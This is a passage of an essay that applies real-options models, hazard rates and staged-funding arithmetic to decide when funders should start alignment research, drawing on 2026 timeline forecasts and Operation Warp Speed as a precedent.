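More money barely shortens some delays. A funder can pay for more places on a training program, but newcomers still need time to develop research judgment, and supervising them takes experienced researchers' time away from research. Experiments that depend on earlier results have to run in sequence, although AI systems that design and run experiments may shorten each round. Before adopting a new method, developers have to test it, check that it doesn't make their models worse, and fit it into a training schedule they may have set months earlier. A funder can involve developers early or pay for engineering help, but it can't decide for them. Reviews between funding stages also add to the lead time if the team stops work during them.

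Spending can also run into shortages. Jeon notes that manufacturers were projected to make 837 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 but made less than 4 percent of that, and that a shortage of advanced lithography machines delayed new chip factories. Jeon and Nishihara cite a study of the US housing market in which building times grew during the boom because construction hit bottlenecks. Alignment research could face similar shortages if many funders decided at once that little time was left. They would compete for the same supervisors and computing power, and everyone's lead time could grow. This is a risk for a funder who plans to start on the last useful date, since others may have picked the same one.

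### How long past alignment methods took

The history of alignment methods provides a rough check on lead times, which have varied widely between methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published by Christiano, Leike and colleagues in June 2017, reported experiments with video games and simulated robots. OpenAI made language models trained with this approach the default for its paying developers in January 2022, four years and seven months later. It had already offered them in a test version for more than a year, so the time to first commercial use was closer to three and a half years.

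Two later methods from Anthropic seem to have gone from publication to use in only months. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., December 2022) described a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic released Claude, trained with this method, in March 2023. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025) described separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such classifiers in May 2025.

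These dates are weak evidence about lead times. Lead time begins with the first funding, but a company can publish a paper when the work is nearly finished, so the short gaps may mostly reflect when Anthropic chose to publish. The starting point is also debatable. Constitutional AI builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and counting from the 2017 paper would give almost six years instead of three months. All three examples are successes because a method that developers never adopted has no adoption date. Researchers at AI companies also did much or all of the work, so they had less trouble getting a developer's attention than an outside grantee would.

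When a funder acts can depend on which precedent it uses. With five years until the deadline, a lead time of three months would let the funder wait more than four and a half years, while a lead time of four years and seven months would leave only five months. For a new direction at an outside organization, the longer figure is probably the better guide, because it is counted from an early demonstration rather than a nearly finished product. Even so, it leaves out the work before the 2017 paper.

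## When nobody knows the date

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so funders can't count back from a deadline to find the last useful start date. They have to work with probabilities instead.

The simplest way to model an unknown arrival date is with a hazard rate, λ, which is the rate per year at which transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If λ is constant, the chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is e^(−λt). A hazard rate of 0.1 means about a 10 percent chance of arrival in the next year and an even chance within about seven years.

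If the hazard is constant, ten years without the event don't change the chance that it happens in the eleventh. Miltersen and Schwartz (2007), in *Real Options With Uncertain Maturity and Competition*, make the same assumption about when a research project or a search for oil succeeds. The project's value then doesn't depend on how much time has passed, so a short formula can replace a very difficult calculation. They concede that the assumption may be unrealistic in some situations. AI is probably one of them, but it makes sense to begin with the simple case.

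### The rule for starting now

Suppose a direction costs I and is worth V with probability p. The lead time is L years, and waiting D years reveals whether the direction is good. A funder who starts now pays I for certain and gets V only if the direction is good and the work finishes before transformative AI arrives:

p × V × e^(−λL) − I.

A funder who waits pays only if the direction turns out to be good and transformative AI has not arrived in the meantime. The results then come D years later:

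p × V × e^(−λ(L + D)) − p × I × e^(−λD).

Subtracting one from the other shows that starting now is better if

p × V × e^(−λL) × (1 − e^(−λD)) > I × (1 − p × e^(−λD)).

The left side is the expected benefit lost by waiting. Work that starts promptly finishes in time with probability e^(−λL), and the delay turns a fraction 1 − e^(−λD) of those successes into failures. The right side is the expected savings from waiting, since a funder who waits keeps I if the direction is bad or transformative AI arrives first.

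In the running example, V is 400, p is 0.4, I is 10, the lead time is three years and the wait is one year.

| Hazard rate per year | Even chance of arrival within | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 140.7 | 143.8 |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 127.7 | 127.2 |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 108.5 | 103.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 55.1 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 25.7 | 19.2 |
| 0.8 | 10 months | 4.5 | 4.7 |
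| 1.0 | 8 months | −2.0 | 1.5 |

Starting now is better than waiting only when the hazard rate is between about 0.05 and 0.79. Below 0.05, transformative AI is so unlikely to arrive in any given year that the benefit lost by waiting is smaller than the 6 or so that the funder saves by learning first. Above 0.79, even a prompt start has at most about a 9 percent chance of finishing in time. Waiting therefore loses little benefit, and the funder does better to keep its money for a year and spend it only on a direction it knows is good. Above 1.23, even a certainly good direction is not worth funding.

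Shorter timelines therefore do not always favor starting a project. A funder whose estimate of the hazard rate rises from 0.02 to 0.3 should stop waiting, but one whose estimate rises from 0.5 to 1.0 should no longer start three-year projects.

The gap between the two choices is also much smaller than it was with a known deadline. When transformative AI was certain to arrive in three and a half years, waiting lost the whole 150. With a random date, the advantage of starting now peaks at about 10, when the hazard rate is about 0.27. A year's delay usually makes no difference, because transformative AI usually arrives before either version of the project would finish or after both have.

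The range of hazard rates at which starting now is better than waiting depends on the research direction. If success is worth 4,000, the range is about 0.004 to 1.65. If success is worth less than about 165, waiting is better at every hazard rate, even though the direction is worth funding. Lead time mostly affects the upper limit, which is 2.7 for a direction that takes one year and 0.39 for one that takes five. A funder who thinks the hazard rate is around 0.5 should start the one-year direction today and hold off on the five-year one.

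The upper limit also assumes that the work always takes exactly three years. If completion is instead as random as arrival, as in Miltersen and Schwartz's model, and takes three years on average, the lower limit barely changes, but the upper limit rises to about 5 because the work might succeed within weeks. Few research plans have much chance of that, so the true upper limit for most directions is probably much closer to 0.79.

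### When the payoff is immediate

Economists who study options that may expire without warning usually find that a higher hazard always means acting sooner. Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, give a clean version. An investor can pay C at any time for a project whose value grows steadily at a rate μ, but the opportunity may disappear at any moment, with hazard rate λ. With a discount rate of r, the investor should act when the value reaches

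C × β/(β − 1), where β = (r + λ)/μ.

Here β is the ratio of the yearly loss from waiting to the yearly gain. Suppose C is 10, the value grows at 3 percent, and the discount rate is zero. With a hazard of 5 percent, the investor should wait until the project is worth 25. With a hazard of 10 percent, the threshold is 14.3, and it approaches 10 as the hazard rises further.

The two results differ because Della Seta and colleagues' investor collects the payoff at once. The hazard threatens only investors who are still waiting, so they can escape it by investing. A research funder stays exposed for three more years after paying. If the lead time in the running example were zero, starting now would be better than waiting at every hazard rate above about 0.04, however high. A funder who sees greater danger as a reason to hurry should check that the work would be finished in time to help.

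### When the hazard rate is unknown

Forecasters disagree about the hazard rate itself by a factor of ten or more. Della Seta and colleagues treat such a case by supposing that the rate is either high or low and the investor doesn't know which. If the opportunity survives for a while, the low rate becomes more likely. After *t* years without expiry, the odds in favor of the low rate have grown by a factor of

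e^((λ_high − λ_low) × t).

Learning is therefore quick if the two possible rates are far apart. It is also another reason to wait, since an investor who survives the early period can be more patient. With equal odds on 5 and 10 percent, the average rate is 7.5 percent. An investor who knew the rate was 7.5 percent should act at 16.7, but one who is unsure should wait for 19.3. If the two rates are 4 and 11 percent, which have the same average, the unsure investor's threshold rises to 30.5.

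The paper distinguishes this kind of risk, in which the investor knows the odds, from ambiguity, in which the odds are unknown too. According to a common theory, people dislike ambiguity and plan for the worst case they consider plausible. For someone waiting, the worst case is the high hazard rate, so the theory predicts that ambiguity makes people act sooner.

Della Seta and colleagues tested both predictions on 76 students at Tilburg University. In each of 30 rounds, a student watched the value of a project grow from €9.80 at 3 percent per second and could click to invest €10 at any time. The student earned the project's value minus the €10, or nothing if the opportunity vanished first. At the end, the experimenters paid for one round, chosen at random by computer. Three groups of 18 or 19 students received different information about the chance that the opportunity would vanish each second.

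| What the students knew | Average value at which they invested | Prediction for a moderately cautious investor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 percent, equal odds | €13.61 | €13.94 |
| 4 or 11 percent, equal odds | €15.48 | €15.68 |
| 5 or 10 percent, odds unknown | €15.14 | €12.19 |

The students responded to the wider spread by waiting longer, almost exactly as long as the theory predicts for people who are somewhat averse to risk. But they also waited longer when they didn't know the odds, the opposite of what the theory predicts for people who dislike ambiguity. Both differences from the first group are unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining 21 students learned only that the chance of the high rate was between 20 and 80 percent. They invested at €13.83 on average, which is not clearly different from the first group. The averages are estimates, because in roughly half the rounds the opportunity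 vanished before the student acted.

The students may not have minded the ambiguity. Della Seta and colleagues also suggest that people with vague starting beliefs overreact to news, and here the only news was good, because each second without expiry made the low rate more likely. If the second explanation is right, funders might find an uneventful year more reassuring than they should, because their beliefs about AI are vaguer than any student's beliefs about the computer's odds. Still, the students were making choices over half a minute for a few euros, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

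### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Many forecasters moved their dates in November 2026, mostly because of findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and thought the most likely cause was AI's own help with the research. It found no bottleneck that was about to slow progress.

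The estimate is uncertain: *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and that its attribution of roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI was a subjective judgment. Progress may not have accelerated as much on messier tasks, which nobody can grade automatically. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of this.

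METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and, though uncertain, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

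The assessment measured a speed, which other people turned into dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of that happening by November.

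The group now thinks that in 2027 an AI company will probably have systems it would rather rely on than the best human researchers. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group also extrapolated several trends, including Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated, and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

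Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, also relies on METR's assessment and gives a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects other reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but many people remain skeptical. Several of these forecasts changed because of the same mostly redacted evidence, so they support one another less than their number suggests.

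Longer forecasts rest on different evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power centered on the 2030s early that year. The latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Changing the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, and the respondents answered in 2023, before most of the progress that now worries the other forecasters. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that AGI isn't especially likely to arrive very early and that people should also prepare for it to take 20 or 50 years.

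Recent experience counts somewhat against the longer forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. But this is evidence about how fast capabilities improve, and a forecaster who is right about next year's benchmarks can still be wrong about when AI will transform the world.

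### From a forecast to a decision

If a forecast gives a probability *q* of arrival within *t* years, the matching constant hazard rate is −ln(1 − q)/t. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast about 1.14 years before the end of 2027. The first three rows below treat their 35 to 65 percent as the chance of transformative AI by then. The last row treats the survey's 2047 as a median arrival date 21 years away.

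| Forecast | Hazard rate | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent before 2028 | 0.38 | 41 | 32 |
| 50 percent before 2028 | 0.61 | 16 | 12 |
| 65 percent before 2028 | 0.92 | 0 | 2 |
| Even chance by 2047 | 0.03 | 135 | 136 |

The forecasts with the earliest and latest arrival dates both favor waiting, for opposite reasons. Everyone whose forecast falls in between should start. For example, someone whose median is 2035 has a hazard rate of about 0.08 and gets 116 from starting and 113 from waiting.

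The table requires an event that ends the usefulness of the research, but forecasters rarely choose their milestones for that purpose. A commenter on *Broad timelines* doubted that anyone could define the point at which "AI could take over from humanity", and expected people to argue for years about whether it had passed. An AI that outperforms human researchers might make a three-year human project useless well before it transforms the economy, or it might finish the project in a month.

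A constant hazard rate also gives arrival dates a particular shape, and this matters more than it seems to. Let S(t) be the chance that transformative AI has not arrived after *t* years, whatever the shape of the forecast. In the running example, starting now is better if

160 × (S(3) − S(4)) > 10 × (1 − 0.4 × S(1)).

The term S(3) − S(4) is the chance that transformative AI arrives between three and four years from now. If it arrives earlier, the research is too late whether or not the funder waits, and if it arrives later, the research is in time regardless. So the funder should start if the chance of arrival in that year is more than about 4 percent, or about 6 percent if arrival within the next year is nearly certain. For a decision made at the end of 2026, that year runs from late 2029 to late 2030, so headlines about 2027 are almost no help in estimating the chance.

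Under a constant hazard, a 65 percent chance that transformative AI arrives before 2028 implied that the funder should wait. If the other 35 percent is instead spread evenly over the five years from 2028 to 2032, the chance of arrival in the crucial year is 7 percent, and the funder should start. But a funder who thinks that transformative AI will come either within two years or not for at least ten should wait, because almost none of the probability falls in the crucial year.

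The hazard could rise or fall over time. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to accelerate its own development, which would raise it. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that the yearly chance is unusually high now because developers are scaling up computing power so fast. If Shulman is right and the scaling later runs into limits, the hazard would fall, and transformative AI would arrive either fairly soon or much later.

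Funders unsure which of two hazard rates is right should work out the value of starting and of waiting at each rate and average the results, rather than average the rates first. With even odds on 0.05 and 1.5, the average rate is 0.775, at which starting is worth about 6 and is slightly better than waiting. Averaging the outcomes instead gives 60 for starting and 63 for waiting. The direction is ten times as valuable as the average rate implies because nearly all its value comes from the lower-hazard case, where waiting is better.

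### What a quiet year teaches

The post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people worried about AI should pause and seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as when the post appeared. One commenter objects that most people they know with fairly short timelines think 2032 to 2037 is the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would not surprise them.

The arithmetic mostly supports the reply. Suppose a funder gives even odds to a hazard rate of 0.6, which is close to the middle of the AI Futures forecast, and a rate of 0.08, which corresponds to a median in the mid-2030s. A year without transformative AI raises the probability of the lower rate from 50 to 63 percent. It takes three such years to reach 83 percent. Even then the average hazard rate is about 0.17, so the funder in the running example would still not want to wait.

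When people can measure progress directly, they also learn more from doing so than from watching for transformative AI to arrive. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. They later revised the figure to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, and before adjusting for other factors, the scenario's rapid takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They therefore had evidence that takeoff might come later than in the scenario well before the scenario's date for it.

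Such evidence can reverse quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI agents were completing longer programming tasks than expected. Jurkovic's forecast has moved in both directions. The earlier post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* first put the median for human-level AI in 2027. In February 2026, Jurkovic moved it to the end of 2029 because the predictions for 2025 had been too bullish. In November, according to an edit to the post, Jurkovic moved it back to about the end of 2027 because of METR's assessment.

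Each of these was probably a reasonable response to the evidence. But a funder can't adjust a three-year research direction to a forecast that moves by two years in each direction within one year. A funder that starts and stops work with every update will finish nothing, so it should ask whether each update changes the decision, which most updates wouldn't do in the running example.

### A date that policy can move

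People can change when transformative AI arrives, whereas a financial option's expiry date is fixed. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Jurkovic thinks securing one within a year should be the priority for most people in the field who don't do technical work.

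A slowdown lengthens the time funders can defer, but whether it favors waiting depends on the initial hazard. Halving the hazard from 0.06 to 0.03 turns a case for starting into a case for waiting. A drop from 1.0 to 0.5 does the reverse, because the research then has a reasonable chance of being ready.

The effect of a complete pause is even less obvious. Suppose transformative AI cannot arrive during a pause that begins today, and the hazard rate afterward is 0.6.

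| Length of pause | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 12 |
| One year | 38 | 22 |
| Two years | 78 | 44 |
| Three years | 150 | 84 |
| Four years | 150 | 156 |

A longer pause makes delay more harmful, up to the three years the research takes. Without a pause, the research will probably be late whatever the funder does. With a three-year pause, it is certain to be in time if it starts today, and waiting a year cuts that chance by almost half. A funder who sees governments agree on a two-year pause should therefore hurry. Beyond three years the harm from delay shrinks, and a four-year pause has room for both the wait and the research, so waiting is better. These figures assume that nothing builds up during the pause. If chip makers kept producing and developers resumed with far more computing power, the hazard afterward could exceed 0.6, and time inside the pause would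 be even more valuable.

Funders should be careful about counting on a slowdown before one exists. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), two rivals race to deploy a powerful AI system that may cause a catastrophe, and the winner takes nearly all the gains. Both suffer the catastrophe whichever of them causes it, so its size cancels out when either compares deploying with waiting, and each acts on its fear of coming second. Tan finds that neither a worse catastrophe nor smaller disasters along the way would restrain the race. Making developers liable for the harm, or having the winner share the gains, could restrain it.

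The result depends on each rival expecting the other to deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. An enforceable law or treaty would move developers closer to those conditions. Amodei's appeal alone evidently had not done so by late October, when METR found that Anthropic's own progress had doubled in speed.

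### Spending for a deadline that does not come

A funder that acts on a short forecast may look foolish later, but its loss can be small. Suppose it immediately funds ten directions like the running example, for 100 in total, and transformative AI turns out to be decades away. On average, four of the ten succeed. A patient funder would have waited a year, paid 40 for the same four, and kept 60 for other work. The hasty funder spends that extra 60, which is small compared with the 1,600 that four successes are worth, and it has the results a year earlier.

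The loss would be larger if the funder also paid for speed. At 25 per direction instead of 10, the ten directions would cost 250, and the false alarm would waste 210. The loss could grow further if the funder chose quick fixes for current models over slower work that would have been worth more in a long future. A funder that has spent its whole budget also can't respond to what it learns next, though that is more a problem with the overall budget than with any single grant.

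Repeated false alarms don't multiply the loss on a given direction, because the funder pays for it only once. If a second alarm comes three years later, the work from the first is already finished. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who followed the forecasts in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. A three-year direction that began when Jurkovic first wrote about 2027 would be due around the end of 2027. A funder who waited because of the February edit, then changed its mind in November, would get the same results in late 2029.

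## Staged funding when each review uses up time

Staged funding limits the loss on a bad research direction, as waiting does, but it also lets work on a good one begin. Its weakness is that if the team stops working during a review, all later work is delayed. When transformative AI may be near, a pause of a few months can do more harm than staging prevents.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

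Whether a funder learns anything by waiting depends on the source of the uncertainty. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes two sources in projects whose cost is hard to predict, such as nuclear power plants and new drugs. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the project will take, and a firm can resolve it only by doing the project. Input cost uncertainty is about wages, prices and regulations, which change whether or not the firm is working on the project.

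In Pindyck's model, the expected cost of finishing the project, K, changes according to

dK = −I dt + β√(I × K) dz + γK dw.

Here I is the firm's rate of spending, dt is a short stretch of time, and dz and dw are unrelated random shocks. β is the size of the technical uncertainty, and γ is the size of the input cost uncertainty. When a firm waits, I is zero, which removes the first two terms. The firm makes no progress and gets no new technical information, but input costs keep changing.

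Two of Pindyck's examples show that technical uncertainty can justify starting a project that looks unprofitable, and that input cost uncertainty can justify delaying a profitable one. In the first, the initial phase of a project costs 1 and has an even chance of completing it. If it fails to, the firm needs a second phase that costs 4. The finished project is worth 2.8 and its expected cost is 3, so a firm that had to commit to the whole project would lose 0.2 on average. But a firm that can give up after the first phase expects to gain −1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.4. In the second example, a project worth 3.2 costs 3 today and will cost either 2 or 4 next period, with equal probability. Starting today gains 0.2, while waiting gains 0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6 on average, because the firm would go ahead only if the cost fell to 2.

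Many of the doubts about alignment research are technical. For example, nobody can find out whether a method for detecting deception works on larger models without trying it on them. The price of computing power is more like an input cost, because it changes whether or not the funder pays for research.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derive a rule for how long to keep paying for research that teaches as it goes. They assume that the benefit arrives only if every stage is finished and that the funder can stop at any point. Let C be the expected cost of the remaining work, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how far the truth may lie from the estimate. If σ shrinks in proportion to C as the work proceeds, the funder should continue as long as

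C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right side is the average of only those draws that are at least μ. It rises with μ and with σ, so greater uncertainty makes the funder more willing to go on.

Suppose the remaining work costs 10. With almost no uncertainty, the expected benefit has to be at least 10. If σ is 5, about 7.9 is enough, and if σ is 10, about 3 is enough. Once σ passes 12.5, the funder should pay for a little more work even if the expected benefit is zero, because the funder will stop if the news is bad and continue if it is very good. Roberts and Weitzman chose the link between σ and C partly for convenience, and they note that little is known about how research reduces uncertainty.

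The model assumes that progress can be measured in stages instead of months, and that the funder can review the project continuously without interrupting it. A grant program with a deadline can't make either assumption.

### The running example in two stages

Suppose the first year of work in the running example costs 2 and the other two years cost 8. The first year counts toward the three, and by the end of it the funder knows for certain whether the direction is good. With no deadline, staging is worth

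−2 + 0.4 × (400 − 8) = 154.8.

Starting in full is worth 150, waiting a year is worth 156, and staging is worth 154.8. Staging is worth more than starting in full because the funder loses 2 instead of 10 if the direction is bad. It is worth 1.2 less than waiting because there is a 0.6 chance of losing that 2.

With a known deadline three and a half years away, waiting a year is worth nothing. Staging is still worth 154.8 if the review takes no more than six months. If the review takes seven months, the research finishes a month late, and the funder has spent 2 to learn about a direction it can no longer use.

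When the arrival date is unknown and the hazard rate is λ, let *g* be the length of the pause in years. Staging is then worth

−2 + 0.4 × (400 × e^(−λ(3 + g)) − 8 × e^(−λ(1 + g))).

The funder pays the 2 immediately. It pays the 8 only if the direction is good and transformative AI has not arrived by the end of the review, and the results come 3 + *g* years from now. With a hazard rate of 0.2, which gives an even chance of arrival within about three and a half years, the choices are worth:

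- staging without a pause: −2 + 160 × e^(−0.6) − 3.2 × e^(−0.2) = 83.2
- starting in full: 160 × e^(−0.6) − 10 = 77.8
- staging with a six-month pause: −2 + 160 × e^(−0.7) − 3.2 × e^(−0.3) = 75.1
- waiting a year: 160 × e^(−0.8) − 4 × e^(−0.2) = 68.6

Without a pause, staging beats a full start by 5.4. Each month of pause reduces that advantage by about 1.4, because a hazard rate of 0.2 a year removes about one-sixtieth of the project's remaining value every month. The advantage is gone after about 3.9 months. Waiting a year is much worse than a full start, so staging remains better than waiting unless the pause lasts more than eleven months.

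The next table repeats the calculation for other hazard rates. The last column gives the longest pause for which staging is still the best choice.

| Hazard rate per year | Start in full | Staged, no pause | Staged, six-month pause | Wait a year | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 154.8 | 154.8 | 156 | Waiting is always better |
| 0.05 | 127.7 | 132.7 | 129.3 | 127.2 | 9.0 months |
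| 0.1 | 108.5 | 113.6 | 108.0 | 103.6 | 5.4 months |
| 0.2 | 77.8 | 83.2 | 75.1 | 68.6 | 3.9 months |
| 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.8 | 24.3 | 19.2 | 4.7 months |
| 1.0 | −2.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 8.1 months |

Staging without a pause beats a full start in every row because the team does the same work on the same schedule and the funder pays less on average. It also beats waiting at any hazard rate above about 0.008. A short deadline is therefore a reason to avoid slow reviews, but a much weaker reason to avoid staging. A funder that drops its reviews altogether because time is short gives up information it could have had with little delay.

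The tolerable pause is shortest when the hazard rate is around 0.2 or 0.3, close to the rate at which waiting a year loses most compared with a full start. Staging can make a project worth funding even at a hazard rate of 1.0, where a full start loses money, because the funder keeps the 8 if transformative AI arrives during the first year.

### What the first stage has to reveal

The example favors staging because it assumes that a fifth of the money buys a perfect answer. Suppose instead that the funder learns the answer only after two years, having spent 6. At a hazard rate of 0.2, staging without a pause then gains 2.9 over a full start, down from 5.4, and a pause of about two months cancels the gain.

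Wrong review decisions matter more than late ones, and rejecting good directions does more harm than passing bad ones. If half of all bad directions pass the review, staging loses only 2.0 of its value, because the funder wastes some second payments. If the review wrongly stops one good direction in ten, staging loses 8.5. A full start becomes the better choice once the review rejects more than about 6 percent of good directions, even if the review takes no time. Few people who judge research proposals would claim to be that reliable after a single year, when a promising method may still work badly. The review for a direction like this one should therefore stop only clear failures.

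Staging may also make the work worse. A researcher offered a one-year contract may take a three-year job elsewhere instead, and a team that has to impress a reviewer after twelve months may choose experiments that produce quick results over ones that would settle the question. The calculation leaves out both problems. A funder can reduce them by stating at the start what result would end the grant and promising the rest of the money unless that result occurs.

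### Keeping the information without the pause

The simplest remedy is bridge funding, which pays the team to keep working while the funder decides. In the running example, the second stage costs 4 a year, so six months of bridge funding costs 2. If the direction is good, this money buys work that the funder would have paid for anyway. If it is bad, the 2 is wasted. At a hazard rate of 0.2, staging with a six-month review and a bridge is worth

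−2 − 2 × e^(−0.2) + 160 × e^(−0.6) − 2.4 × e^(−0.3) = 82.4.

Bridge funding recovers 7.3 of the 8.1 that the pause would have lost. A month of idleness loses about 1.4, while a month of bridge funding wastes less than 0.2 on average. Even if the review lasted until the research was finished, the funder would do slightly better than by paying for everything on the first day. A funder with a direction this valuable therefore seems to have no reason to let the team stop.

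A funder can also review the work while it is going on. In *The Valuation of R&D Projects with an Option to Expand*, Brandão, Dyer and Fernandes model a firm that keeps comparing a project's expected revenue with its remaining cost and can abandon a stage halfway through. They contrast this with an earlier model in which the firm must finish any stage it starts, so what it learns partway through can't save money on that stage. In their own model, trouble in one stage also raises the expected cost of the next before the next begins. The firm faces a constant risk that an outside event will make the project worthless, much like the hazard rate here. A grant funder could do the equivalent by talking with the team every month and making decisions in days, because the funder would already have seen most of the evidence.

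Overlapping the stages raises the plan's value further, because it shortens the project. Suppose the team can begin the second stage after six months, before the first ends. The funder then risks another 2 before knowing whether the direction is good, but the research finishes in two and a half years. At a hazard rate of 0.2, the plan is worth 91.3, compared with 83.2 for staging without a pause. However, the second stage's early tasks have to be useful whatever the first stage finds, as software for running large experiments might be.

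A funder with several candidate directions can test them in parallel. Suppose two directions aim at the same problem, each has a 0.4 chance of working, and success in both is worth no more than success in one. The funder could pay for the first year of one and turn to the other only if the first fails, or pay for both first years at once and continue with one that works. With no deadline, testing in sequence is worth 247.7 and testing in parallel is worth 246.9, because testing in sequence sometimes avoids paying for the second test. At a hazard rate of 0.2, testing in sequence is worth 124.1 and testing in parallel is worth 132.3, because a failed first test then uses up a year as well as 2 units of money.

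This assumes that the two directions fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same assumption about how AI models represent their goals, testing one may show whether either would work, and testing the other would add little. A funder who tests in parallel should look for directions that would fail for different reasons.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government used most of these methods at once in Operation Warp Speed, the program it announced in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine typically takes ten years or longer to develop, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. A company usually tests a vaccine on animals, then on people in three trial phases of increasing size, and builds most of its manufacturing capacity only when the vaccine looks likely to succeed. Warp Speed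 aimed for 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how six groups of companies shortened this schedule. Officials at one company said they might normally spend six months reviewing second-phase data before starting the third phase. In 2020 they took three weeks. Every company that had reached the third phase by January 2021 started it before finishing the first. At least half the companies began testing on people without completing certain animal studies, relying on data from earlier vaccines of the same type or running the studies alongside the trials. All six still collected early safety and immune-response data from a small number of people before giving a vaccine to thousands. In the running example, shortening a pause from six months to three weeks raises the value of staging from 75.1 to 82.2.

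The companies also began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were running, often with the government bearing the risk. Gary Disbrow, acting director of the federal agency that signed many of the contracts, explained why in BNN Bloomberg's *Covid-19 Vaccine Push Lacks a Key Ingredient*. Waiting for phase 3 results would have delayed the start of manufacturing by six to eight months, and he thought the lives and income lost in that time would far outweigh the money at risk.

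Warp Speed also backed several vaccine technologies at once. Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes an article by two of the program's leaders, Slaoui and Hepburn, who wanted eight vaccines, two from each of four technologies. The program ended up with six from three technologies, so a flaw in one technology would still not have ruined the vaccines based on the others.

The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists about $18 billion in federal vaccine contracts as of March 2021, including those for one vaccine that another federal program supported. About $13 billion was for the three vaccines that regulators had authorized by then, and nearly $5 billion was for four that they hadn't. Two of those four had promising trial results. The Sanofi and GSK vaccine, which had a $2 billion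 contract, was still in early trials, and Merck had abandoned its vaccine after receiving $38 million. These totals overstate how much the government risked, because some of the money depended on success. According to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, the government promised Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only once it had a working vaccine.

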